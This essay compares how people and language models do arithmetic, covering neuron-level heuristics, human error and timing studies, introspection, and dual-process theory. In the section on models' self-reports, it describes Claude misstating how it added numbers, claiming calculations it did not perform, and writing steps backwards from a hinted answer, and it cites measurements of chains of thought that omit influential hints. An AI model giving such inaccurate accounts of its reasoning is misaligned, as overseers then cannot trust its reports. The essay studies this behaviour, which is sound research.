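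The familiar mistake 7 × 8 = 54 fits the second pattern but not the first, because 54 is the answer to 6 × 9, which shares neither number with 7 × 8 but is close to it in the table. The number 54 is also near 56, even, and in the fifties, all properties that rules in Llama3-8B pick out. A mechanism that adds up partial support for many candidates should make this kind of mistake. Campbell's model works this way and may be the closest human counterpart to the bag of heuristics. However, it was inferred from response times and errors, while the rules in Llama3-8B were found by examining and disabling neurons.

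People are slower and less accurate on larger multiplications, which is called the problem-size effect. One study of about 27,000 users of a practice program found the effect on accuracy. The effect is harder to compare between people and language models, because a forward pass doesn't take more time for a hard sum than for an easy one, so a similar effect can appear only in a model's errors.

People also use heuristics to reject wrong answers. For example, 7 × 8 = 55 breaks the parity rule, because an even number times any whole number is even, and 5 × 7 = 34 breaks the rule of fives, because multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5. In the 1980s, Krueger found that people reject a false product faster when it breaks the parity rule. In 1999, Lemaire and Reder found a similar effect for the rule of fives. They also found that the parity effect grew when more of the false answers in the experiment broke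 the rule, which suggests that people rely on the check more when it is more useful.

These rules ignore most of the problem, so people can use them to reject a wrong answer but not to confirm a right one. For example, 7 × 8 = 54 passes the parity test, although the correct answer is 56. Some neurons in Llama3-8B also respond to parity or to the last digit, but they help to produce an answer, while the experiments with people tested how they judge proposed answers.

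People may not apply a parity rule at all. Lochy and colleagues argued in 2000 that odd answers may look wrong simply because three-quarters of products are even. In their experiment, people were slow to reject false even answers to problems with two odd numbers, although the parity rule also excludes those answers. Relying on familiarity with even numbers would still be a heuristic, but a cruder one than the parity rule.

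Interference from the multiplication table may also affect harder problems. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) gave 32 students all 106 problems that multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit number and have an answer below 100. For each problem, they counted the entries in the table from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 that share at least one digit with the problem or its answer. For 2 × 12 = 24, these include 9 × 9 = 81, which shares the 1, and 6 × 9 = 54, which shares the 4, though neither helps to solve the problem.

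Students were slower and made more mistakes on problems with more such entries. Problem size explained 9% of the variation in response times, and the number of entries explained another 37%. Problems with a 5 are easy, perhaps because they share digits with fewer entries.

The share of 37% probably overstates the interference. People can multiply by 10 and 11 using simple rules, and when Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi left these problems out, the additional share fell to 14%. They emphasise that an effect remained, but the drop suggests that the simple rules produced a good part of the original result. A correlation across problems also can't show directly that the unneeded entries were active in anyone's memory.

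### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A person might round 59 up to 60 and correct for it afterwards, or split both numbers into tens and units.

| Step | Rounding | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 + 1 = 60 | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| 2 | 36 + 60 = 96 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| 3 | 96 − 1 = 95 | 80 + 15 = 95 |
| To remember on the way | take off 1 | 80 |

Both routes are serial, meaning the steps come one after another and the last step depends on the results of earlier ones, so the person has to keep something in working memory, the small store for information in current use. She gets 96 if she forgets to take off the 1, and 85 if she loses the ten from 15.

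Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, measured how much these methods depend on working memory. They told adults to solve sums by retrieval, splitting or counting while also keeping track of boxes that lit up on a screen. Retrieval was the fastest. Making the second task harder slowed all three strategies, counting the most. It slowed splitting no more than retrieval, perhaps because adults who split a sum can remember the answers to some of its parts.

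The sum also requires a carry. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, people with little math anxiety averaged 5.1 seconds on harder additions without a carry and 6.9 seconds on those with one, and their accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. Llama3-8B was more accurate than this, though on a different set of problems, so human accuracy does not obviously justify saying that people reason about such sums and the model does not.

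Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer on one path, finds its last digit on another in parallel, and then combines the two. A person who splits the numbers into tens and units also combines two partial results, but these are exact: 80 and 15 add up to 95. The model's estimate of about 92 approximates the whole answer, and it is useful only because the last digit corrects it.

The contrast between serial people and parallel models is only partial. People work serially from one step to the next, but they may work in parallel within a step. If Campbell's account of retrieval is right, remembering that 6 + 9 is 15 involves competition among many stored facts at once. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi also suggest that retrieval and calculation may race each other on harder problems. The model runs its paths in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it.

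### The same sums in the street and at school

How well people calculate also depends on things other than the numbers. Ayala-Cuesta and colleagues found that students solved additions slightly faster after reading about someone receiving an object than after reading about someone losing one. This happened only when the two proposed answers were close together, and one result for subtraction contradicted the researchers' prediction. Anxiety has a larger effect. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, the anxious group took 10.9 seconds on additions with a carry, about four seconds longer than the other group, although both groups did equally well on tests of planning and comparing quantities.

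In a 1985 study, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann found a much larger difference among young street vendors in Recife, Brazil. Acting as customers, they asked five children aged 9 to 15 what various purchases would cost or how much change was due. Later they gave the same children a formal test of similar calculations, with pencil and paper available.

| Setting | Correct answers |
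|---|---|
| Selling in the street | 98% |
| Word problems in the formal test | 74% |
| Bare sums in the formal test | 37% |

A 12-year-old coconut seller showed how the street method worked when the researchers asked him for the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. He knew that three cost 105, so he counted 210 for six and 315 for nine, then added 35 for the tenth to get 350. His method was slower than adding a zero, which is how children learn to multiply by ten at school, but it was exact and used a price he already knew from selling coconuts. In the formal test, the children more often tried the written methods they had learned at school and made mistakes carrying them out.

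The children's 37% on bare sums was therefore a poor measure of their competence. But the study doesn't show whether the setting, the wording or the method made the difference, because all three changed together and there were only five children.

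## Is a network's heuristic the same kind of thing as a person's?

The coconut seller in Recife worked out the price of ten coconuts from the price of three, and that method describes what he did, not what any one of his neurons did. In the studies of language models, a heuristic usually describes what one neuron does. For example, Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron in layer 30 that most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05". They label it with two rules, one for a result of 5 and one for results between 4 and 6. The next numbers it promotes are 948 and 891, which fit neither rule.

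A critic can therefore object that the double-standard argument uses "heuristic" for two different kinds of thing. Most of the evidence for its first premise, that models combine heuristics, describes the models' neurons, while the evidence about people describes their behavior.

### Three levels of description

The usual way to state this objection comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that we have to describe any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

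Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums and may do so by starting with the units and carrying. A child who adds in columns may be using the same algorithm, although the register runs it on wires and the child on neurons. Two systems can also compute the same thing by different algorithms, as when two adults add 59 to another number and one rounds the 59 up to 60 while the other splits both numbers into tens and units.

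| Level | An adult who rounds | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the result? | The sum | The sum, in 97% of cases |
| What are the steps? | 59 + 1, then 36 + 60, then 96 − 1 | Many partial results add support to possible answers |
| What are the parts? | Neurons, in ways that are mostly unknown | A few attention heads and about 200 neurons in each later layer |

A neuron that promotes numbers near 5 belongs in the bottom row for the model, while an adult's rounding of 59 to 60 belongs in the middle row for the person, so comparing them is like comparing a transistor in the cash register with the child. The transistor only switches on and off and the child follows a method, but that difference doesn't show whether the register and the child add in the same way.

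A cash register adds even though each of its transistors only switches on and off, and people reason even though each of their neurons only fires. So the fact that each neuron in a network does something narrow can't show that the network doesn't reason. To show that, a critic has to find fault with the steps the neurons carry out together.

The "bag of heuristics" is partly a claim about those steps, because it describes how partial results combine into an answer. That part belongs in the middle row. The first premise therefore holds despite the objection, but it needs a human counterpart from the same row. Rounding is a poor match because it is exact and its steps come one after another. A better match is Campbell's model of how people remember multiplication facts, in which stored facts compete until one is strong enough. This comparison is narrower than "people use mental shortcuts too",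 and it depends on a theory of human memory that psychologists have tested only through people's behavior.

### What human neurons respond to

We can also compare the bottom rows directly, a network's neurons with a person's. Researchers can seldom record single neurons in people, and most of what they know about them comes from patients with electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientists Andreas Nieder and Florian Mormann and their colleagues recorded 585 neurons while nine such patients did simple sums. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

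A screen showed the first number, then an instruction to add or subtract, then the second number, with a short pause after each. The patient then chose an answer from 0 to 9. The numbers went up to 5 and appeared either as dots or as digits. The instruction was either a sign or a German word ("und" for adding, "weniger" for subtracting). The patients got 98.5% of the answers right.

Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, looked for cells that responded to the numbers, and Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, looked for cells that responded to the instruction. The two papers report identical neuron counts for each part of the region, so they are apparently two analyses of the same recordings, not independent confirmations of each other.

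Both teams also trained a decoder, a program that predicts from the neurons' activity what the patient was seeing or had to do. The table gives the share of cells that responded to each kind of information, how often the decoder was right, and how often it would have been right by guessing. About 1% of cells would pass the single-cell test by chance.

| Information | Cells that responded | Decoder right | Guessing |
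|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dots, 1 to 5 | 16% | 66% | 20% |
| Digit, 1 to 5 | 3% | 39% | 20% |
| Add or subtract | 5 to 6% | 73 to 74% (hippocampus) | 50% |

A cell that preferred three dots fired most at three, less at two or four, and less still at one or five. Cells that preferred a digit were more selective, and their activity dropped sharply for every other digit. Only six cells responded to both dots and digits, so the two groups were largely separate. *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, also found neurons that respond to zero, both as an empty set and as a symbol.

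The cells for adding and subtracting responded to the operation itself, not just to how the instruction looked. When Kutter and colleagues trained a decoder only on words and tested it on signs, or the other way round, it still recognised 73% of additions and 69% of subtractions from activity in the hippocampus. That activity was stable, so a decoder trained at one moment also worked later in the same sum. In the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, the pattern of activity kept changing, so the decoder worked only for the moment it was trained on.

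When the second number appeared, the share of single cells that responded to the operation dropped to chance, but the decoder could still identify the operation from hippocampal activity until the end of the trial. The information was apparently spread over many cells, each too weakly selective to pass the test individually. Labeling neurons one at a time, in a brain or in a network, can miss such information.

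### Comparing neurons with neurons

Some of these cells resemble neurons in Llama3-8B. A cell that fires most at three dots and less at two or four has a preferred range, as the model's range neurons do. The cells for adding respond to both a word and a sign. Similarly, the neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied matter for sums in symbols, code and words. Since brains also contain neurons with narrow numerical preferences, having such neurons doesn't disqualify a network from reasoning.

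But the resemblance doesn't extend to the answer. The human cells responded to the numbers and the operation. Kutter and colleagues (2018) found no more cells that responded to the result than expected by chance in the pause before the patients answered, when the patients had all the information they needed. The recordings therefore don't show how a brain gets from 3 and 2 to 5. In Llama3-8B, many of the most important neurons respond to the result and raise its score.

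This is weak evidence that brains lack result neurons, because the electrodes covered only the medial temporal lobe. The 2018 paper suggests that this region probably receives information about quantity from parietal and frontal areas that are more involved in processing numbers. In the 2022 paper, Kutter and colleagues speculate that the parahippocampal cortex briefly stores the instruction while the hippocampus may "do the math". They add that testing this will require finer analysis, ideally with experiments that disrupt the neural activity.

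The human evidence mainly lacks such experiments. A decoder shows that information is present in some cells, but not that the brain uses those cells to calculate. Researchers can disable 28 neurons in a model and see whether it can still add. In people, surgeons have interrupted counting and calculation by applying electric current to the brain, and Fresnoza and colleagues disturbed multiplication with magnetic pulses, but these methods affect a whole patch of brain at once. The patients in the single-neuron studies also made too few mistakes for researchers to compare right answers with wrong ones.

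Other recordings cover more of the brain in less detail. *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations* describes 20 epilepsy patients who judged longer sums, such as whether 8 − 3 + 2 = 6, and were right 83% of the time. Their electrodes reached many of the areas thought to do arithmetic but did not isolate single neurons. The analysis covered only activity before the equals sign, in sums that the patients got right.

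Nobody has traced how a person does a sum from question to answer, as researchers have done for 226 − 68 in Llama3-8B. The neuron recordings therefore don't show whether people add with a bag of heuristics, as a defender of models might claim, or with something more principled, as a critic might. A person could follow an exact method, such as rounding, even if each neuron involved contributes only a small and unreliable part.

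### Can people say how they did it?

An adult can choose to round 59, tell a friend that she did, and try another method if the answer looks wrong. No single neuron can do these things, in a brain or in a network. These abilities are a more promising place to look for a difference between people and models, as long as we compare the person with the whole model, including whatever it writes out. When critics say that people know what they are doing and models don't, they often have in mind the ability to report a method.

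Psychologists have known for decades that people's reports of why they chose something can be badly wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers at a stall to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

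Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation don't observe the cause of their choice. They think of a plausible reason someone would choose a pair of stockings, such as the quality of the knit, and give it as their own. An onlooker would give much the same explanation, which suggests that the shopper has no special access to the real cause.

People's reports of how they do arithmetic have a similar problem. In *Telling Stories* (2001), Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft asked adults to solve simple problems and report their strategies. Some instructions hinted that people usually remember the answers, others that people use a variety of methods, and the reports shifted in the direction of the hint. The instructions may have changed the methods as well as the reports, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how many reports were false. But a figure such as "63% retrieval" depends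 partly on how the researchers worded the instructions.

People report some kinds of thinking more reliably than others, though. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what passes through their working memory, especially if they report it at once. An adult who rounds 59 to 60 has to remember to subtract 1, so she can report that step. How she recalls that 6 + 9 is 15 doesn't pass through working memory in the same way, which is why psychologists can still argue about whether people retrieve the smallest sums from memory or count.

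We can also check people's reports of their steps against their mistakes and response times. If someone says she added 36 and 59 by rounding 59 to 60, her typical mistake should be 96, but if she says she added the tens and ones separately, it should be 85. Working through steps should also take longer than remembering the answer, and in the experiments it does. So people's reports are good evidence about the deliberate part of a calculation but poor evidence about the rest.

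### Can models?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is not how it got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, which describe the school method, but had to learn to do arithmetic within a forward pass without such help, so it developed a different method.

If this is right, Claude's mistake resembles that of the stocking shoppers. Both explanations come from a general idea of how such things are done, not from the process that produced the answer. However, most adults who add 36 and 59 could correctly say whether they rounded or split the numbers, because they took those steps one at a time. Claude did the calculation within a single forward pass, so it is fairer to compare asking Claude how it got the answer with asking a person how she remembered that 6 + 9 is 15.

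A chain of thought gives a model something closer to deliberate steps, but Anthropic found that the steps Claude writes only sometimes match its internal computation. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal features showed it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted number.

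In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues measured how often models fail to mention such hints. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A model that "works on paper" may therefore still fail, like the shoppers, to report what influenced its answer.

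Other studies from 2025 found some accurate reports that models could hardly have copied from human writing. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options, such as apartments, according to randomly generated preferences. The training examples contained only choices, not how much each feature counted. The models could still report these weights with moderate accuracy, and practice at reporting made them more accurate, even about preferences the practice had not covered. A model may do this by working out what it would choose in various cases, not by observing how it chooses, but people may learn about their own preferences that way too.

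Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested self-reports that come closer to observation. He added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so guessing doesn't explain the successes. But noticing an injected pattern is very different from describing how one adds two numbers, and a 20% success rate would be a poor reason to trust such a description.

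People and models therefore differ in degree in how accurately they report their reasoning. People are much better at reporting the steps they take deliberately, but both are bad at reporting fast processes that leave no record of their steps. A standard that required reasoners to describe correctly how they reached every conclusion would exclude the shoppers as well as Claude. Requiring this only for deliberate steps would be fairer to people, and models would sometimes meet that standard.

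### Does shared misreporting prove anything?

Defenders of models sometimes argue that since people can't report their own reasoning faithfully either, we have no grounds for refusing to say that models reason. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman calls this bad logic in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026). People's and models' reports both leave things out, but that doesn't make them indistinguishable. Even if they look alike, she sees no solid reason to believe that similar processes produce them.

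She is right that similar errors are not evidence of similar mechanisms. A broken watch and a watch set to the wrong time zone both show the wrong time, but for different reasons. Likewise, the resemblance between Claude and the stocking shoppers doesn't show that they work in similar ways. Both may borrow a plausible story, but researchers would have to test that hypothesis separately on each.

The double-standard argument doesn't need that inference. It needs only the fact that people misreport their reasoning and the judgement that they reason anyway. Together, these imply that faithful reporting can't be a requirement for reasoning, whatever causes the errors. Hullman's objection defeats the further inference that models reason as people do, or that they reason at all, but it doesn't defeat the argument against requiring faithful reports.

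Hullman also argues that we have words such as "reasoning" and "belief" partly because we notice a difference in ourselves between really reasoning or believing and only acting as though we do. For example, someone may choose a job by following a pattern and sense that she hasn't really thought about it. On this view, the words get their meaning from subjective experience, and applying them to a machine based on its output leaves out part of what they refer to.

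This would be a real difference between people and models if reasoning depended on that experience. But how we first noticed something doesn't determine what it is. People learned about heat by feeling it, and a thermometer that feels nothing can still measure it. The sense of having reasoned is also sometimes wrong, as it was for the shoppers who were confident that they had judged the stockings. Hullman could answer that heat exists whether or not anyone feels it, while reasoning may not exist without the experience of it. She would need an argument that reasoning requires experience, and her post doesn't offer one.

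When a reader replied that he saw no machine emotions but was less sure about machine reasoning, Hullman wrote that people may go on using such terms for machines where it helps. She worries that machine learning researchers equate human and machine processes on the basis of their outputs, and that they treat mathematics and coding, where language can fully capture the reasoning, as the model for all thought. The studies of arithmetic are less open to this complaint than most, because they examine the mechanism.

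## Do dual-process theories count intuitive thinking as reasoning?

People can usually report the steps they take deliberately, but not how they remember that 6 + 9 is 15. Dual-process theorists make roughly the same distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking, often called System 1 and System 2, terms Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Critics of language models sometimes say the models have only System 1. Whether such a model could reason depends on whether intuitive thinking counts as reasoning when people do it.

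### What defines the two types

Psychologists have attached so many properties to the two kinds of thinking that the theory is easy to misread. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) separated the few features that define each kind from the many that only tend to go with it. They also replaced the word "system", which suggests two particular places in the brain, with "Type 1 and Type 2 processing".

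| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; involves cognitive decoupling |
| Some features that often go with it | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based |

Autonomous processing runs by itself once triggered. For example, an adult who sees 2 + 2 can hardly help thinking of 4. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the world. Someone who plans what to do if she misses the last train, for instance, has to imagine missing it without believing that she has.

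The features in the bottom row don't always occur together. For example, a person can apply a rule in working memory quickly and carelessly, which is still Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich also reject the popular idea that Type 1 processing causes all errors and Type 2 processing always gives correct answers.

Type 1 processing is not the same as using a heuristic. Remembering that 6 + 9 is 15 is probably Type 1 but involves no heuristic. Someone who deliberately checks whether a product should be even is using a heuristic in Type 2 processing. Adding 36 + 59 by splitting the numbers into tens and ones uses both types, because an adult recalls 6 + 9 automatically but has to keep the 80 from 30 + 50 in working memory.

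### The bat and the ball

The best-known example comes from Shane Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Many people answer 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so:

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10
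2b = 0.10
b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. People who answer 10 cents seem to treat the bat as costing $1.00 and subtract that from the total. This is a heuristic, because it ignores the words "more than the ball". It works in many everyday problems that give the price of one item, but here it gives twice the correct answer.

Frederick combined this problem with two similar ones in the Cognitive Reflection Test and collected the scores of 3,428 people, most of them students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three. Only 17% got all three right, and 33% got none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), just under half of the students had a perfect score.

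The people who answered 10 cents estimated that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Frederick also noted that people do much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, (37 − 13) / 2 = 12, but the subtraction takes some effort, so no wrong answer comes to mind at once. Many people who fail the bat-and-ball problem can therefore probably do the algebra.

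Evans and Stanovich favour a "default-interventionist" explanation of such mistakes. Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, here 10 cents, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene to correct it.

### Which type is reasoning?

Dual-process theorists sometimes use the word "reasoning" to include intuitive thinking and sometimes to exclude it. In the summary of their paper, Evans and Stanovich reserve the phrase "higher order reasoning processes" for Type 2, but they describe their whole subject, including Type 1, as human reasoning. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, say the tradition holds that reasoning comes in two types.

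If only Type 2 processing is reasoning, an experienced doctor who recognises a rash at a glance isn't reasoning, and neither is a chess player who sees a good move immediately. This would exclude much skilled human problem-solving. If both types are reasoning, a critic can't deny that a model reasons just because its answers are fast and automatic. Either definition is consistent, as long as the critic applies it to both people and models.

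Evans and Stanovich think that rationality belongs to a whole person and never to a process inside her. Her ability to recognise faces, for instance, can be efficient or inefficient, but not rational or irrational. If the same is true of reasoning, a person reasons using both Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and neither type itself reasons, any more than a neuron does.

A critic can accept this and still hold that something can reason only if it can intervene in its own intuitions. That claim is plausible if good human reasoning depends mainly on such interventions, so it matters how often people need them.

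### Right the first time

In *Fast logic?* (2017), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking people to answer twice, first immediately and then again after extra time. To prevent deliberation before the first answer, they set a tight deadline and had people keep something else in mind, such as a pattern of dots. This memory task occupies working memory, which Type 2 processing needs, so the first answer should come from Type 1 processing.

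According to the corrective picture, people who end up with the right answer should usually have started with the wrong one. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, nearly everyone who finally says the ball costs 5 cents should have first said 10 cents under time pressure. But in experiments, more than half of the correct final answers followed a first answer that was already correct. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, found this even for the bat-and-ball problem, in a series of seven studies.

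Some intuitions therefore already follow the logic of the problem, and people use the extra time to check them. Practice is one likely source of these intuitions. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post, says that the correct answers to the other two problems in Frederick's test come to its writer's mind because of trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth. On the bat-and-ball problem, the writer still thinks of the wrong answer first.

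People who give the wrong answer may still have some sense of the logic. *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* describes experiments in which people with biased first answers were often sensitive to the conflict between their answer and the problem. It also notes that correct final answers are infrequent. Most people who fail such a problem get both their first and final answers wrong, so the experiments show that good intuitions explain many of the successes, but not that most people have those intuitions.

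Some people may also deliberate before the deadline. Someone quick at algebra might halve the 10 cents in a few seconds, and her answer would then look like an intuition. But unless this happened very often, the finding is evidence against the view that logic enters human thought only when slow deliberation corrects a fast mistake. Deliberation may still correct some mistakes, since some people did change a wrong first answer to a right one.

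### One process or two?

Some psychologists deny that there are two types of thinking. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so one theory can explain both. They added that the features said to distinguish the two types don't consistently occur together. Six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but a strict two-type theory would permit only two.

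Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory in psychology could meet such a standard, and that only the defining features have to occur together. They agree that rules can describe both intuition and deliberation, but deny that this bears on whether the two depend on different mechanisms.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret people's errors. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, 71% of people accepted the invalid argument that, since nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see this as a conflict between two rules, one about logic and one about plausibility, and see no need for two kinds of process.

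Evans and Stanovich concede that the conflict alone doesn't establish two processes. Their evidence is how people judge when they have to hurry or remember something else. If these conditions only made the task harder, people would guess more, but they judge more by plausibility and less by logic. A single-process theorist can answer that the logical rule takes more time and memory to apply, so these conditions impair it first. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, goes further and finds their model similar to the single-process theory they oppose.

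In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the complaint about features. They argued that mental processes don't fall into two groups, because whether they are intentional, controllable, conscious or efficient varies too independently. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear intentionally but with little effort. Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and two colleagues replied that year that their theory doesn't require these features to go together.

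The reply protects the theory but makes it less useful to critics of language models. If Type 2 processing doesn't have to be slow, conscious or logical, critics can't infer from a model's speed or logical mistakes that it lacks such processing. They have to show that the model lacks something like working memory or decoupling.

Prystawski and Goodman found a case in which people under time pressure did not seem to switch types of thinking. Their participants learned how five lights in a row were connected, with each pair of neighbours either always the same or always opposite. They then saw the state of one light and predicted another. Half had only five seconds for each prediction. The researchers expected this group to do well on neighbouring lights and guess about distant ones, but accuracy fell at least as much for neighbours as for the others.

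It looks as though people in a hurry went through the same steps and made more mistakes at each one. Two mistakes cancel out in this task, because each one only turns "on" into "off" or back. If p is the chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of a correct answer after n steps is:

½ × [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

A prediction three lights away is right 76% of the time when p = 0.1, but 53% of the time when p = 0.3, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers also trained small language models on the task and took their predictions from earlier layers, so that each step used less computation. The models' accuracy fell much as people's did.

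In this task, then, the effect of haste looks more like a gradual reduction in reasoning than a switch to another system. But the lights in the task don't suggest a tempting wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't test the cases where the distinction between the two types seems most useful. Prystawski and Goodman also acknowledge that people may have reasoned carefully and run out of time.

### Do seconds match tokens?

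Researchers who apply dual-process theory to AI usually compare a forward pass to Type 1 processing and a chain of thought to Type 2. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, for example, treats "System II" in machines as the ability to do better by using more computation when answering. The comparison is natural because a forward pass is quick and a chain of thought is slow and serial, but these features only tend to accompany the two types of processing.

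Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of thinking time in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave the same seven kinds of problem to people and to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both.

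Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report how closely one model's token counts tracked people's response times. For that model, DeepSeek-R1, the correlation within a task was 0.57 on average (1 would be perfect), so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in response times between problems. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but this was calculated from only seven points, one for each task.

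Hu and Wang found a similar match in two other models, which also wrote more for harder arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down on sums written in digits but not on sums written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. A model that was merely wordy would be unlikely to reproduce this difference. They also report that the match stayed the same at low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, but this adds little because the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote.

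Length may also have less to do with working through a problem than these results suggest. Hu and Wang describe work by Vankov and colleagues in which a model wrote long passages even for 2 + 2. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers a study that found the opposite of de Varda's pattern, although the study's benchmark started from only 40 tasks. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning matched human times much less closely than DeepSeek-R1 did, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.64.

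Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that on the same problem, people spend less time when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while reasoning models write more when wrong. This difference doesn't show up in averages over many problems. People may give up or accept the first answer that occurs to them, whereas the models seem to keep going without finding the solution.

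Even a perfect match would not show that a chain of thought is Type 2 processing. Recalling a sum is probably Type 1, but people take longer to recall some sums than others, so response time rises with difficulty within both types. The models in Hu and Wang's study wrote more on the "intuitive reasoning" task than on any of the other five.

### Heuristics early, planning late

Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, looked for a shift from heuristics to planning within a chain of thought. They gave four models, including GPT-4, problems like this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy's 5 to Walter's 7 to Judy's 9.

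A model that picks out facts sharing a name with the question will mention Judy's mother's apples, even though they are irrelevant. This heuristic describes the whole model's written behaviour, not a single neuron. When the researchers added an irrelevant fact that shared a name with the question to ordinary school word problems, Google's PaLM2 used it in 58% of them, compared with 18% for an irrelevant fact that didn't share the name. For GPT-4, the figures were 36% and 21%.

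The problems in the main experiment took five steps to solve. The researchers supplied the correct solution up to a certain point and recorded whether the model continued with the right fact or a tempting irrelevant one. The models chose the irrelevant fact more often when more steps remained. This trend was clear in PaLM2 and GPT-4 and weaker in the other two models.

Aoki and colleagues compare this with people, who tend to try a heuristic first and think harder if it fails. The resemblance is loose. The models chose more sensibly when they had fewer steps left to plan, which the researchers attribute to a limited ability to look ahead. The models didn't reject a heuristic answer and replace it with a better one. Similarly, a chess program that always looks three moves ahead plays better when checkmate is three moves away than when it is ten, although its method stays the same. The study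 tested only what the models wrote, and all four models are now old.

### Where the mapping fails

Working memory is the most serious difficulty for the mapping. In people, all deliberate tasks share the same limited working memory, which is why remembering a pattern of dots interferes with solving a problem. A forward pass can use every token in the prompt and in the text written so far, often many thousands, so the model doesn't need a chain of thought to keep the question available.

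A language model does need a chain of thought to pass the results of long calculations from step to step, so a chain of thought is more like paper than working memory. Paper makes a task easier for Type 2 processing, but a person still has to decide what to write and how to use it.

Cognitive decoupling is harder to judge. A model can write that the ball might cost 10 cents, work out that the total would then be $1.20, and reject the idea. The written text shows hypothetical thinking, but the studies of how models add do not show whether the network also keeps the supposition separate from what it otherwise treats as true.

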